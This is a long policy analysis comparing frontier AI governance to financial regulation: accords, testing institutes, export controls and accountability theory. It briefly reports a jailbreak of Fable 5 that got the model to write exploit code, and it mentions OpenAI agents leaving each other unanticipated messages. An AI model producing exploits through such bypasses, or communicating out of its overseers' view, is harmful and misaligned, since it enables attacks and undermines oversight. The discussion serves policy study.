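The Trump administration's substitute for a regulator is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the president signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the government announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

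Each company promises four layers of control, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026):

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any faults.
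3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that carries out its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Listed companies in the United States organise their financial reporting in much the same way, but accounting standards define what a correct figure is, a public board inspects the auditors, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. The accord provides none of these safeguards. Its auditors are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor can check that an alarm works if the developer has installed one to detect agents contacting outside servers, but may have no control to test for behaviour the developer never thought of, such as agents leaving each other messages, as OpenAI's did in July.

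The accord initially gave no dates. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The force told the companies to report incidents and started work with a 120-day clock (Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the SEC during Trump's first term. On 3 December, members of the force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as the White House stated them.

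By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put the technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The dates make the accord easier to check, because outsiders will know in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The timetable includes no deadline for finishing an audit, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and no requirement to publish the result.

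The accord could still gain legal force through federal consumer law or a new statute. The Federal Trade Commission has long used consumer law to pursue companies that break published privacy promises, and a company that announced an auditor and never hired one might be open to a similar case. But Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, not the Commission, as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would go further and require federal testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day, but Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse and the president opposes federal legislation.

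Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Washington accord and the Paris Declaration. Google, Meta and xAI signed only the accord, while Microsoft and Mistral signed only the declaration. The two texts are compatible, since both call for outside evaluation and neither sets a threshold. The declaration is more open because it commits signatories to publishing results, while the accord keeps the auditor's findings inside the company.

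### The network of testing institutes

Setting a threshold requires a test that gives the same result wherever it is run. The body closest to that work is a network of government institutes that evaluate advanced AI models. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names in 2025, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

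The members have tested models together, mainly to find out whether their methods agree. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. In a larger exercise in 2025, members tested two openly available models, from Google and Mistral, with prompts in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and automated graders and human reviewers sometimes disagreed about which answers were harmful. A third exercise, also in 2025, covered AI agents.

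The results show how much work a common standard needs, though they are little help in judging which model is dangerous. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in one attempt out of five. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of 20 per cent, while one that allows ten, and counts the task as done if any of them works, will report about 89 per cent. A rule banning models that score above 50 per cent would forbid the model in one country and permit it in the other, unless the rule also fixed the number of attempts.

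The institutes do not want to make such rules themselves. In October the British institute said it would contribute expertise to an industry-wide effort to develop best practice, which could later feed into formal technical standards, but that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). The same text refers to an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the American institute under yet another name. Developers give the British institute access voluntarily, and it cannot stop a release.

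The network's influence therefore depends on others adopting its methods. The signatories in Paris recognised that it could make evaluation methods and results easier to compare, which is its clearest endorsement from governments so far. As in the Basel Committee, officials from national agencies do the technical work, but most of these agencies have no domestic rulebook to which they could add the results. The European Commission is an exception because its AI Office enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models.

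### The United Nations, the G20 and China

The two UN bodies on AI have the widest membership but the least involvement in testing. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested parties, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI. Both give every UN member a voice, including countries that no smaller forum invites, but neither imposes obligations on companies.

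The Security Council could do more, since it can bind every state, as it did on terrorist financing. It met on AI on 23 September. Altman told the Council that OpenAI would slow down and called for national and international standards, according to Stan's article on the Standards Authority. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so a binding measure could pass only if neither blocked it.

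Both countries also belong to the G20. The United States, its chair in 2026, has cut the agenda back to a few themes, including lighter regulation and new technologies, which makes a strict text on AI unlikely. The G20 leaders' summit was due near Miami in mid-December. Britain chairs next, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to use the post to broker a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc).

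In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a headquarters in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that November. Its stated aims are coordination between countries and wider access to AI, especially for developing countries, whereas the Western texts mostly address the dangers of models that few countries can build. A government in Africa or South-East Asia might reasonably care more about access than about thresholds. Chinese companies also develop the strongest open-weight models, so a frontier AI standard that they ignored would leave out some of the models that are hardest to withdraw.

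The table sets the venues beside FINRA, the only one in it with power to punish a company.

| Venue | Who decides | Text | Whom it covers | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA, for comparison | FINRA's board, with SEC approval | Detailed rulebook | Nearly all American securities brokers, by law | Fines, suspension or expulsion, with appeal to the SEC and the courts |
| G7 at Évian (June) | Seven heads of government, after hearing company heads | Political statements; the companies proposed a standards body | No company directly | Nothing |
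| Call for Control (September) | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | One page of requests | Addressed to companies, governments and UN members | Nothing |
| White House accord (September) | The president and six companies | Four layers of control, with dates added in December | The six signatories | No stated penalty; possible loss of reputation |
| Paris Declaration (November) | Nine governments and nine companies | Three commitments, without thresholds | The signatories | No stated penalty; national law, where it exists |
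| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first | None published; standards planned for testing, incidents and auditors | Companies that join | Undefined |
| Network of testing institutes | Government institutes, by agreement | Joint tests and methods | Models that developers make available | Nothing |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | UN members; the panel's experts write its report | Annual scientific report; summaries of discussions | No company directly | Nothing |
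| G20 | Heads of government, including those of the US and China | Communiqués | No company directly | Nothing |
| China's proposed organisation | Member states | Proposal of July 2025 | States that join | Not specified in the proposal |

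## Whether the channels that worked in finance will work for frontier AI

Proposals for governing frontier AI keep borrowing from finance. Brookings pointed to FATF and the Basel Committee, and Hassabis started from FINRA. The argument behind such proposals has four steps:

1. Informal bodies in finance wrote rules that came to bind banks even in countries with no seat in the room.
2. They succeeded because a few states hosted the market, national regulators had legal powers, outsiders could check compliance, the leading states could deny access to those who stayed out, and members feared a common crisis.
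3. Frontier AI meets enough of these conditions.
4. Similar channels will therefore set the norms for frontier AI.

The history in step 1 is sound, although some countries adopted Basel I mainly on paper. Step 2 is weaker because it relies only on successes. In the early 1990s the Basel Committee and IOSCO, the international network of securities regulators, tried to agree on minimum capital for securities firms. New York and London hosted much of the market, the regulators had legal powers, and capital was about as easy to count as it was for banks. The talks failed in 1992, when Richard Breeden, the SEC's chairman, rejected the proposed minimum as too low. The Basel package of 2017 stalled in much the same way once the United States hesitated. So the argument also needs the condition that the state with the largest market wants a common rule.

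### Where the developers and the chips are

Frontier AI is more concentrated than banking was. In 1988 most of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese, so the United States had to bargain with Japan. Today the three strongest AI developers are all American. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany together.

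The American government also decides who may buy the best American chips. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (US Department of Commerce, 2026) describes an agreement to let Qatar import tens of billions of dollars' worth. The same month, the department's export control bureau issued a rule to stop customers in restricted countries from using such chips remotely, through data centres elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

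The American lead over China is smaller than you would expect from the investment figures. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, judged that K3 had largely caught up with the American models released in June. A company that lost access to an American model in June could have switched to K3 five weeks later without giving up much, whereas a bank that lost access to New York had no comparable source of dollars.

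### Which governments could adopt a standard

A Basel standard becomes law because the officials who agree on it can have it written into rules at home. Few governments could do this for frontier AI, but the European Commission can. Its AI Office can fine developers and demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. Before those powers took effect in August, a Commission spokesman said the Commission would use them to get access to Anthropic's Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on the largest models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. China's internet regulator makes companies register generative AI services and assess their security before offering them to the public. Britain and Japan have testing institutes but no law that lets them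 stop a release.

The main gap is in the United States, where bank supervisors already had the legal power to adopt Basel I but no federal agency has a similar power over frontier models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) points out, expressly created no licensing requirement. California and New York can enforce their own laws, but neither has a seat in the G7 or the network of testing institutes. The federal government can license exports, and it used that power ten days after the order.

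### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair software flaws. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

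At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

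The letter used an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to the citizens of every country, including allies. It is also unclear whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never receives the weights or the code. The department could reply that a rival can "distil" a model by training a new one on many of its answers. The essay responds that the rules on sharing technology with foreigners in the United States already exempt compiled programs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in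 Canada, sued the government on 23 June.

### What became of the "trusted partners"

When the G7 leaders met in Évian that Monday, representatives of several countries asked the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the opening dinner about giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies (Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*). Allies wanted the models partly to strengthen their defences against hackers. President Macron led further talks on the idea with the other leaders and the heads of AI companies (Bloomberg, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models*, 2026). The summit's joint statement promised closer coordination on AI, but there is no public sign that the G7 agreed on who would qualify as a partner or how.

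The government and Anthropic settled the matter between themselves. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

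Foreign governments had no such settlement. On 1 July the European Commission said that the EU's cybersecurity agency had not received the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that Commerce can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit. The same article quotes Omran Sharaf, an official from the United Arab Emirates, who wanted trusted partners to apply similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed".

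The phrase "trusted partner" survived as the name of an American programme for companies. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed in July. CNBC's sources said the White House would decide which companies got early access to new models, although an official said timing and scope were up to the developers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary in name only. The organisation is a persistent critic of the president, but OpenAI's behaviour two weeks after the Anthropic order supports that description. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that by September companies were still struggling to find out how to join.

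Europeans disagreed about what the order meant. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* treats it as the arrival of the long-feared "kill switch" that would let Washington turn off technology Europe depends on. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues against reading it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The order's scope supports Christakis, since the order also cut off foreigners living in the United States and some of the engineers who had built the models.

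Exclusion was effective in finance because banks and countries could keep or regain access by meeting a condition. In 1987 a foreign bank could protect its access to New York and London by holding more capital, and a grey-listed country gets off the list by completing its action plan. Whatever its motive, the order set no such condition, so no foreign government could have regained Fable 5 by changing its own laws. The United States has shown that it can deny access to frontier AI, perhaps more abruptly than it ever could in banking. But while the threat has changed the behaviour of American developers, it has not yet led other countries to adopt a standard.

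### What an outsider can check

Basel I's 8 per cent ratio was a crude measure of safety, but any supervisor could calculate it and get roughly the same answer. There was no comparable measure in the dispute over Fable 5. In the weeks before the launch, American and British officials and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal method of defeating them. Commerce then acted on one report. Anthropic repeated the report's tests on other models and found that even its small Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but Commerce's letter gave no details that would have let an outsider check either view.

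There is no agreed way to rate such a bypass, usually called a jailbreak. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to find. The technique in Amazon's report would score low on the first, since weaker models did just as well. It might score high on the third, because Anthropic describes it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Its overall severity would depend on the weight given to each criterion, which the published proposal does not specify.

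Hacking is probably the easiest danger to test, since an attack on a practice system either works or fails. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, which Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists as hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Testers cannot run the real experiment in a laboratory for most of the last three.

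This limits which norms could spread through the finance channels, but some still could. An official in any country can find out whether a developer has published a safety framework, hired an outside auditor or reported an incident within 72 hours. Duties like these could spread as the 8 per cent capital ratio did. They would probably share its weakness, because a developer could meet all of them and still release a dangerous model, just as a bank could meet the ratio and still hold many risky loans.

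Secrecy makes copying harder. The Basel Committee publishes its standards and the grades it gives its members, whereas the June executive order relies on classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency (Ropes & Gray, *Trump’s AI cybersecurity order*, 2026). The administration finished the detailed framework in August and kept it secret. In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

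There are good reasons to hide some of this, since a list of the systems a model can break into would help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass a published test. Bank supervisors also keep much of what they learn about individual banks confidential, but they publish the rule itself. A regulator in Kenya could therefore copy the 8 per cent ratio from a public document, but it cannot copy a classified benchmark.

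Even Britain lost its privileges for a time, though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the institute saw them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). It dropped the request in October, which The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interprets as a softer line on international safety work.

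### Shared danger and rivalry with China

When Bankhaus Herstatt closed, its creditors in New York lost money the same day. Failures like that gave supervisors a selfish reason to care about other countries' rules. Frontier AI gives them a similar reason, since a criminal in one country can use a poorly protected model from another to attack a hospital in a third. The G7 leaders were concerned enough to ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess, among other things, how frontier models could affect financial stability (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

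Governments also fear losing to each other. After Kimi K3 appeared, David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He worried that American rules would slow American companies while other countries ignored them. Bank supervisors had faced the same dilemma, but among friendlier countries. The twelve countries behind Basel I were the United States, its allies, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland. The Soviet Union was not a serious competitor in Western lending, so leaving it out did not put their banks at a disadvantage. China joined the Basel Committee in 2009, when the rules were two decades old.

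A frontier AI standard would either need China's consent or leave a close competitor unbound. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only shallow cooperation in any body that includes both the United States and China. If that is right, allies could still agree on light duties such as reporting incidents, but each would hesitate to accept a heavier one, such as withholding a profitable model. It is also unclear whether Washington wants a common rule of either kind. The administration has signed an accord with its own companies, stayed out of the Paris Declaration, and changed its mind about British testing within weeks.

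### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues addressed several of these problems in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an international organisation that would set minimum standards for the oversight of civilian AI and certify countries, not companies, after checking whether each government enforced the standards. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries. Even countries that cared little about safety would have a reason to join, because they would otherwise lose export markets. Trager and colleagues modelled the proposal on the international regulation of aviation and shipping, and on FATF.

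In aviation, a UN agency sets safety standards under a treaty signed in 1944. The American aviation regulator assesses whether each foreign regulator enforces them. If one falls short, its country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. Mexico's airlines were under this restriction from May 2021 until September 2023, by which time the Mexican authority had improved its oversight. A body that certified AI regulators would not need to inspect every model, just as the Americans did not need to inspect every Mexican aircraft.

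The United States would itself fail the same test if it were applied to frontier AI, because its national government has no AI regulator to assess. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a customs officer cannot see whether a washing machine's designer used a model from an uncertified country, whereas an airport can see which airline a plane belongs to. Chips are easier to control, and the American government already licenses their export. If it made licences depend on the buyer's country adopting a safety standard, it would have something close to the leverage that spread Basel I. The bureau's announcement of the November rule mentions no such condition, only the need to protect sensitive technology.

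### The Basel chair's advice and the Financial Stability Board

Pablo Hernández de Cos made a looser comparison while he was chairman of the Basel Committee, when he urged world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for AI, the business website Verdict reported. Wilson Chan, who runs a data company, told Verdict that developers could assess risks much as banks run stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis. Suneet Muru, an analyst, objected that financial regulators guard against harm, whereas AI regulators also have to protect a technology that brings economic benefits. That objection is weak, because banks bring economic benefits too.

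Luke Budka, who directs AI work at a firm called Definition, objected to the comparison with finance because anyone can download an open model and run it on a personal computer, while running a large bank requires a licence and an account at the central bank. His objection applies more to the people who use models than to the companies that train them, because those companies need enormous numbers of chips and are easy to find.

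Financial regulators have started to send AI norms through their own channel, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up in 2009 to coordinate finance ministries, central banks and regulators. In June 2026 the FSB published a draft of 12 "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. Under the draft, for example, boards should approve an AI strategy, and firms should rank their uses of AI by risk and keep humans in charge of important decisions. Freas, Werry and Simon explain in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* that the practices are non-binding and are not new international standards. Freas and colleagues still expect the text to influence supervisors, and they advise clients to measure themselves against it.

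They are probably right, because every bank already has a supervisor. One medium-sized bank in the FSB's case studies used generative AI to draft credit proposals. The tool cut the work from more than a day to 15 minutes, but it extracted financial data correctly only about 80 per cent of the time. If a supervisor found that nobody at such a bank checked the drafts, it could order a remedy under its existing powers and use the FSB's text to show what good practice looks like.

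The practices would affect a frontier developer much less. The advice on suppliers comes closest. Banks complained that they can see little of a supplier's training data or model, yet remain legally responsible for the results. A supervisor can tell a bank to demand more information, but a single bank has little bargaining power over one of a handful of developers. If supervisors in many countries made thousands of banks ask for the same thing, the developers might give in, and the norm would become binding through contracts. European supervisors have a more direct route, since an EU law on digital resilience lets them oversee technology suppliers that are critical to finance. Their first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Google and Microsoft. However, the law is meant to keep banks running, and it gives supervisors no say over whether a developer should release a model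 that can help to make a weapon.

The FSB's work therefore supports a narrower conclusion than step 4 of the argument. Finance's channels can set norms for AI inside firms that a regulator already supervises, but frontier developers are not among those firms.

### Rival forecasts

Kerry and colleagues, who work at Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, predicted in February 2025 that overlapping networks would remain the only kind of cooperation able to keep up with AI. They think duplication is useful because one forum can fail without stopping the others. They compare this to the internet, which engineers, companies and others run through loosely connected groups, though they acknowledge that AI raises a much wider set of public questions. The forecast has held up well as a description, since forums have multiplied. Its claim about speed looks weaker after June,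 when one government and one company settled their dispute in 18 days while the G7 was still discussing who might count as a partner.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and OpenAI's co-founders, including Altman, have proposed a treaty body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Eisenhower proposed that agency in December 1953 and it was founded in July 1957, which is quick for a treaty organisation but slow compared with the pace of AI development. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and the nearest equivalent for AI is chips, so a treaty that limited the largest training runs could start by counting them. Such a treaty would need both the United States and China, but the United States voted against even appointing the experts on the UN's scientific panel.

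The evidence for competing blocs is stronger on chips than on safety. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, while still waiting for Mythos. China has proposed an organisation of its own. But the American side is not a cohesive bloc. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) notes that the leaders at Évian agreed on common methods for assessing models while their governments were spending heavily to depend less on the United States. An executive at Cohere told Axios that governments would join Pax Silica, work with the American system where they could, and "build around what we can't".

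A fourth group expects, or at least wants, national law to come first. Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argue in Lawfare that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls but can regulate it at home without stifling competition. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that the government uses blunt tools because it has no trusted process for judging a model's risks. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic, whose models the government had just switched off, also asked for statutory rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

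This forecast fits the record best, since the binding safety duties on frontier developers have come from the EU and from individual countries and states. It is also more compatible with the finance argument than it appears, because Congress gave American bank regulators their power over capital four years before the pact with Britain and five years before Basel I. A network of AI regulators would need a similar American law behind it. Members of Congress have introduced early bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, but Congress is deadlocked over AI.

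## The argument that informal forums escape accountability

Voters can remove legislators who pass a national law they dislike, but they have no similar power over the Basel Committee, FATF or the three companies planning a standards authority for frontier AI. Critics conclude that informal forums make rules for people they never have to answer to, and call this an accountability deficit. The officials in these forums do answer to someone, often to several people at once, but seldom to the people the rules burden most.

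### What accountability requires

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another. The second party can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences. Bovens calls the second party a "forum", but this section calls it the "account-holder" to avoid confusion with informal forums. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the account-holder can impose them. An ombudsman who cannot punish an agency can still expose its mistakes, and parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

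Suppose a bank supervisor agrees in Basel to a low risk weight for mortgages, and the mortgages later go bad. She is accountable if a parliamentary committee can summon her, ask why she agreed, and press the government to replace her or cut her agency's powers. If she only gives a speech explaining her reasons, she has been transparent but has not been held to account.

Transparency gives information to those who can hold a body to account, but it does not give anyone that power. The Basel Committee publishes its drafts and final standards, yet no outsider can require its members to explain a choice. Participation does not count as accountability either, because a bank or charity that answers a consultation does so before anyone has made the decision. Legitimacy is the broader question of whether people have good reason to accept a body's authority. A jury can be legitimate even though jurors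 give no reasons and face no penalty for an honest mistake. A colonial governor could answer strictly to a ministry in London and still have no legitimacy among the people he governed.

Accountability also has several purposes. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* lists control over those who make rules, protection against abuse of power, and better performance. A body can do well on one and badly on another. The Basel Committee learned from its mistake when it rewrote its market-risk rules after banks' models failed in 2008, but the public still had little control over the new rules.

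### Seven ways to hold the powerful to account

The most useful list of mechanisms comes from Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*. They found seven at work in international politics:

- Hierarchical: a superior can damage a subordinate's career, as the UN Secretary-General can with UN officials.
- Supervisory: states oversee an organisation and can restrain it or remove its head, as they do through the World Bank's executive board.
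- Fiscal: a funder withholds money, as some governments have done with their UN dues.
- Legal: a court rules against an official or an agency.
- Market: investors or customers take their money elsewhere.
- Peer: similar organisations judge a body's conduct and may stop cooperating with it.
- Public reputational: a body loses standing with the general public.

Other constraints on power do not count as accountability. In a draft of the article, Grant and Keohane (2004) illustrate this with Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian president. NATO's 1999 war against Serbia was coercion, but his trial in The Hague was accountability because a court applied an accepted standard to his conduct. Bargaining does not count either. If the German supervisor blocks a proposal in Basel, this checks the other supervisors' power, but nobody has had to explain their actions.

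Grant and Keohane also distinguish two models of who may hold the powerful accountable. Under the delegation model, the people who gave them their power may do so, and under the participation model, the people their decisions affect may. In a national democracy, voters belong to both groups. In international bodies the two groups differ, so the World Bank can satisfy the finance ministries that fund it and still fail the poor people its projects affect.

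The table applies the seven mechanisms to five bodies. JTC 21, which writes the European standards for AI, is the example of a European standards committee.

| Mechanism | Basel Committee | FATF | JTC 21 | G7 | Planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Each official has a superior at home | Each delegate has a superior at home | Experts answer to their employers | Officials answer to leaders, who have no superior | Staff would answer to a chief executive |
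| Supervisory | Central bank governors and heads of supervision endorse major decisions | Members' ministers set the mandate | The Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference | None | No government would supervise it |
| Fiscal | The Bank for International Settlements funds the secretariat | Members pay contributions | Employers pay for most experts' time | No common budget | Probably the member companies |
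| Legal | None over the Committee; courts can review national rules | None over FATF; courts can review national laws | The EU's Court of Justice can interpret harmonised standards | None | Ordinary law, above all antitrust law |
| Market | None | None; banks react against listed countries | Slight; companies may comply in another way | None | Customers could ignore its certificates |
| Peer | Members grade each other's rules | Members evaluate each other | National bodies can reject a poor text | Other leaders can withhold cooperation | Other developers and testing institutes could refuse to recognise it |
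| Public reputational | Strong after a banking crisis, otherwise weak | Criticism from charities has changed one standard | Campaigners and the European Ombudsman | Press coverage of summits | Press and public critics |

The Basel Committee and FATF look reasonably accountable in the table, but in the supervisory and fiscal rows they answer to their own members, or to the central banks behind them. A supervisor who concedes too much in Basel may suffer for it at home, but one who agrees to a rule that harms a non-member such as Kenya will not. Peer reviews don't solve this problem, because reviewers check whether a government has followed the rules, not whether the rules are any good.

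JTC 21 does best in the table because the law behind it gives the Commission and the Court a role. The planned Authority does worst. It is modelled on FINRA, which the SEC oversees, but the companies dropped that oversight from their design. The G7's column is nearly empty, yet its members have the closest tie to voters of anyone in the table, because each leader can lose office at home. About a tenth of the world's people live in G7 countries.

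These results fit Grant and Keohane's ratings of whole classes of bodies. Grant and Keohane judged the constraints on multilateral organisations strong and those on networks of national officials "quite weak". On this view, the quieter meetings of regulators deserve more attention from protesters, who usually target the World Bank and the IMF.

### The deficit argument in four claims

Critics of informal forums put the case in different ways, but most versions depend on four claims:

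1. People bound by a rule should be able to hold its makers to account.
2. The texts of informal forums bind people in practice.
3. A government's right to reject a text does not restore control, because rejecting it costs too much.
4. The people who write the texts do not represent those bound by them, or the regulated industry has captured them.

If the first three are true, many people live under rules written by people who do not answer to them, either directly or through their own governments. This accountability deficit does more harm when the writers are unrepresentative or captured, but even an honest and balanced committee can be unaccountable to the people its rules affect.

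### Whether good results are enough

The best reply to the claim that rule-makers must answer to those they bind is that people often accept authority because it works. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say in decisions, and output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. Voters do not choose interest rates, but most accept an independent central bank as long as prices stay fairly stable. A capital standard that prevents bank failures could earn acceptance in the same way.

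Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane developed a version of this view for international bodies in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They think it is unrealistic to demand full democracy from such bodies. They judge a body by whether it avoids serious injustice, does better than any feasible alternative, and keeps to its own procedures and stated goals. Outsiders must also be able to get reliable information and contest what the body does.

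The claim's second weakness is that it is hard to say who is affected. Grant and Keohane observe that if being affected by a decision gave people a right to take part in it, anyone who buys petrol could demand a seat at OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. "Bound by a rule" is narrower than "affected by a decision", but it still leaves hard cases. A Basel standard binds banks, but a bad one harms depositors, borrowers and taxpayers.

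Good results are a sound defence only if somebody outside the body can check them. Banks' value-at-risk models seemed to work until 2007. Averages can also hide who was made worse off. Basel I raised capital ratios in the rich countries while its risk weights made loans to many poorer ones more expensive, and a body that answers only to the rich countries has little reason to look for such effects. Buchanan and Keohane accept much of this, which is why they insist that information be available and that decisions be open to challenge. The claim therefore holds in a weaker form. People bound by a rule need to be able to find out how it has worked and to make the people who wrote it respond, but they need not have voted for the rule or for those people.

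### Whether governments can say no

It is well established that informal financial standards bind governments in practice. Governments rewrote criminal laws to escape FATF's grey list. *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (Jones, 2020) reports the findings of a four-year project on why countries with young financial markets and small banks that have never operated abroad are adopting the Basel standards, which are meant for large international banks with trillions of dollars in assets. The earlier study of East Asia found that such countries sometimes adopt a standard on paper and tolerate breaches, so the standards constrain them less than their laws suggest. Even so, these countries have to use scarce officials to write and administer the rules.

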